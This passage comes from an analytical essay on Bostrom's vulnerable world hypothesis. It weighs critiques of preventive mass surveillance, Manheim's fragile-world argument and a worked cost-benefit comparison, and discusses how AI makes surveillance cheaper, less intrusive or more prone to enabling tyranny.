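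The mechanism is plausible, although a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. Attackers also come from free societies. Ye's main collaborator in the story is an American billionaire driven by radical ecology, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy. The mechanism's importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but it would only have to double if they stop half. Partial surveillance that people deeply resent may therefore be worse than none. The staff of a monitoring station would also be well placed to do damage, as Ye is when she sends her reply from inside a secret military base.

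Adding to Bostrom's argument, Ćirković recommends limiting the influence of totalitarian movements and helping people leave them. This might gain time even if some attackers remained.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would speak for the humanity that such measures are supposed to protect. They are responding mainly to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat threats to human survival as a matter of security. They argue that powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's, and that a "global security elite" could end up enforcing existing hierarchies. They add that emergency powers justified by a risk may never end, because a risk is only a possibility of harm, whereas a threat is specific and can pass.

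They describe Bostrom as advocating exceptional measures, but Ćirković replies that they misunderstand him, because he makes the measures proportional to the danger. Their question about power is still a good one. Bostrom accepts that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower imposed a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already sets unequal rules, recognising five states as nuclear powers and barring its other members from having nuclear weapons. A similar surveillance regime could monitor every private laboratory in the world but exempt the military laboratories of the countries that ran it.

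### Dangers that nobody intends

Even perfect policing can't stop a disaster that involves no crime. David Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could collapse from an accumulation of useful technologies that depend on one another. If a system needs all its parts and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent with 100 parts and 39 per cent with 500. Real parts also share hidden dependencies. After the 2011 tsunami, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single Japanese factory, which had closed.

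Manheim argues that companies will spend too little on preventing such failures, because much of the damage falls on others. Moderate spending can even make things worse, because it prevents small failures that would have served as warnings, and people then build more complicated systems. He concludes that preventive policing would not reduce this danger, but global governance and limits on some technologies plausibly would.

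His claim that fragility must keep growing depends on several assumptions that he lists, including that critical industries will keep choosing efficiency over robustness and that engineers will keep failing to foresee some breakdowns. He admits that computer networks are a partial exception because their designers planned for failure. But the weaker claim that some disasters have no culprit is hard to dispute, and it makes the Panopticon a less general remedy than it first appears.

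The Panopticon could also add to the fragility, because billions of tags running the same software would share the same flaws. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million of the Windows computers it was meant to protect, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

### Comparing the two dangers

Whether to build a surveillance system in advance depends on five quantities:

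- p is the chance, over the next century, of a vulnerability that only mass surveillance could stop.
- w is the chance that a warning comes early enough to build the system then.
- e is the chance that the system would work.
- a is the added chance of lasting tyranny from building it now.
- k is how bad that tyranny would be, compared with the devastation.

Leaving aside the other costs and benefits, building early makes sense if

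p × (1 − w) × e > a × k

The numbers in the table are only illustrations. Each row changes the starting case as described.

| Case | Devastation prevented | Expected harm from tyranny | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: p = 10%, w = 50%, e = 80%, a = 3%, k = 1 | 4% | 3% | Build |
| The vulnerability is half as likely (p = 5%) | 2% | 3% | Wait |
| Early warning is more likely (w = 80%) | 1.6% | 3% | Wait |
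| Tyranny is twice as bad as devastation (k = 2) | 4% | 6% | Wait |
| Tyranny is twice as bad, but safeguards are better (k = 2, a = 1%) | 4% | 2% | Build |

Nobody knows any of these values well enough to choose between the rows. But one avoidable mistake is to use the probability of the whole vulnerable world hypothesis for p, which would be far too high. For example, if the hypothesis had a 20 per cent chance of being true, Type-1 vulnerabilities accounted for a third of that chance, and narrower measures could handle half of those, p would be only about 3 per cent.

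The value of *k* may well be above 1. Civilisation could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, as Europe recovered from the Black Death, but it might never escape a worldwide tyranny with no rivals. The value of *a*, however, could be negative if Bostrom is right that a careful system would prevent a panicked government from building a worse one.

A global institution could settle disputes between nuclear powers or supervise their weapons without watching people in their homes. A reader could therefore accept much of Bostrom's case for global governance and still reject the Panopticon.

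### What AI changes on both sides

When Bostrom published his paper in 2019, software could not reliably follow a person's activities over a whole day. AI models now interpret images and speech much better, and Roodman and Bye's estimate that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold each year suggests that analysis won't stay expensive for long. If the cost of watching one person were a dollar an hour today and fell at that rate, it would reach Bostrom's 1.6 cents in about 19 months. Their estimate covers exam questions and games rather than video, so the true figure could be quite different.

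Automated analysis of surveillance data removes an old limit on tyranny, the need for many people to carry it out. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people. The same ratio worldwide would require about 45 million employees. Human forces can also hesitate or refuse to act, as in October 1989, when security forces in Leipzig held back from a crowd of about 70,000 demonstrators. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that a centralised AI police force could reliably suppress any resistance, and adds that a ruler with such a force would have less need to kill people to stay in power.

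AI could also make monitoring less intrusive. A program can examine a recording, report only whether it shows one forbidden act, and delete the rest without any person seeing it. Checks by companies that host AI models or synthesise DNA spare customers from being watched at home, but they work only while attackers depend on those companies. A surveillance tag worn around the neck would do little against an AI system that runs on a distant server and plans an attack there.

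Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether people could design surveillance that stops catastrophes and protects liberty at least as well as today's laws do. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provably" means backed by mathematical proof where possible and by very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He finds it surprising that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done so little harm to individuals, given how much they know. He also notes that past surveillance systems mostly had little outside oversight or effective competition, so there are obvious improvements to try.

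The comparison with Apple is less reassuring for a world system, because Apple's customers can buy another phone, sue or complain to a regulator, and journalists in other countries can expose abuses. A proof about the software would also not stop a government from ordering engineers to replace it. Requiring several countries to approve each use would help, but approval takes time, and the argument for building the system in advance is that governments may have only hours to act.
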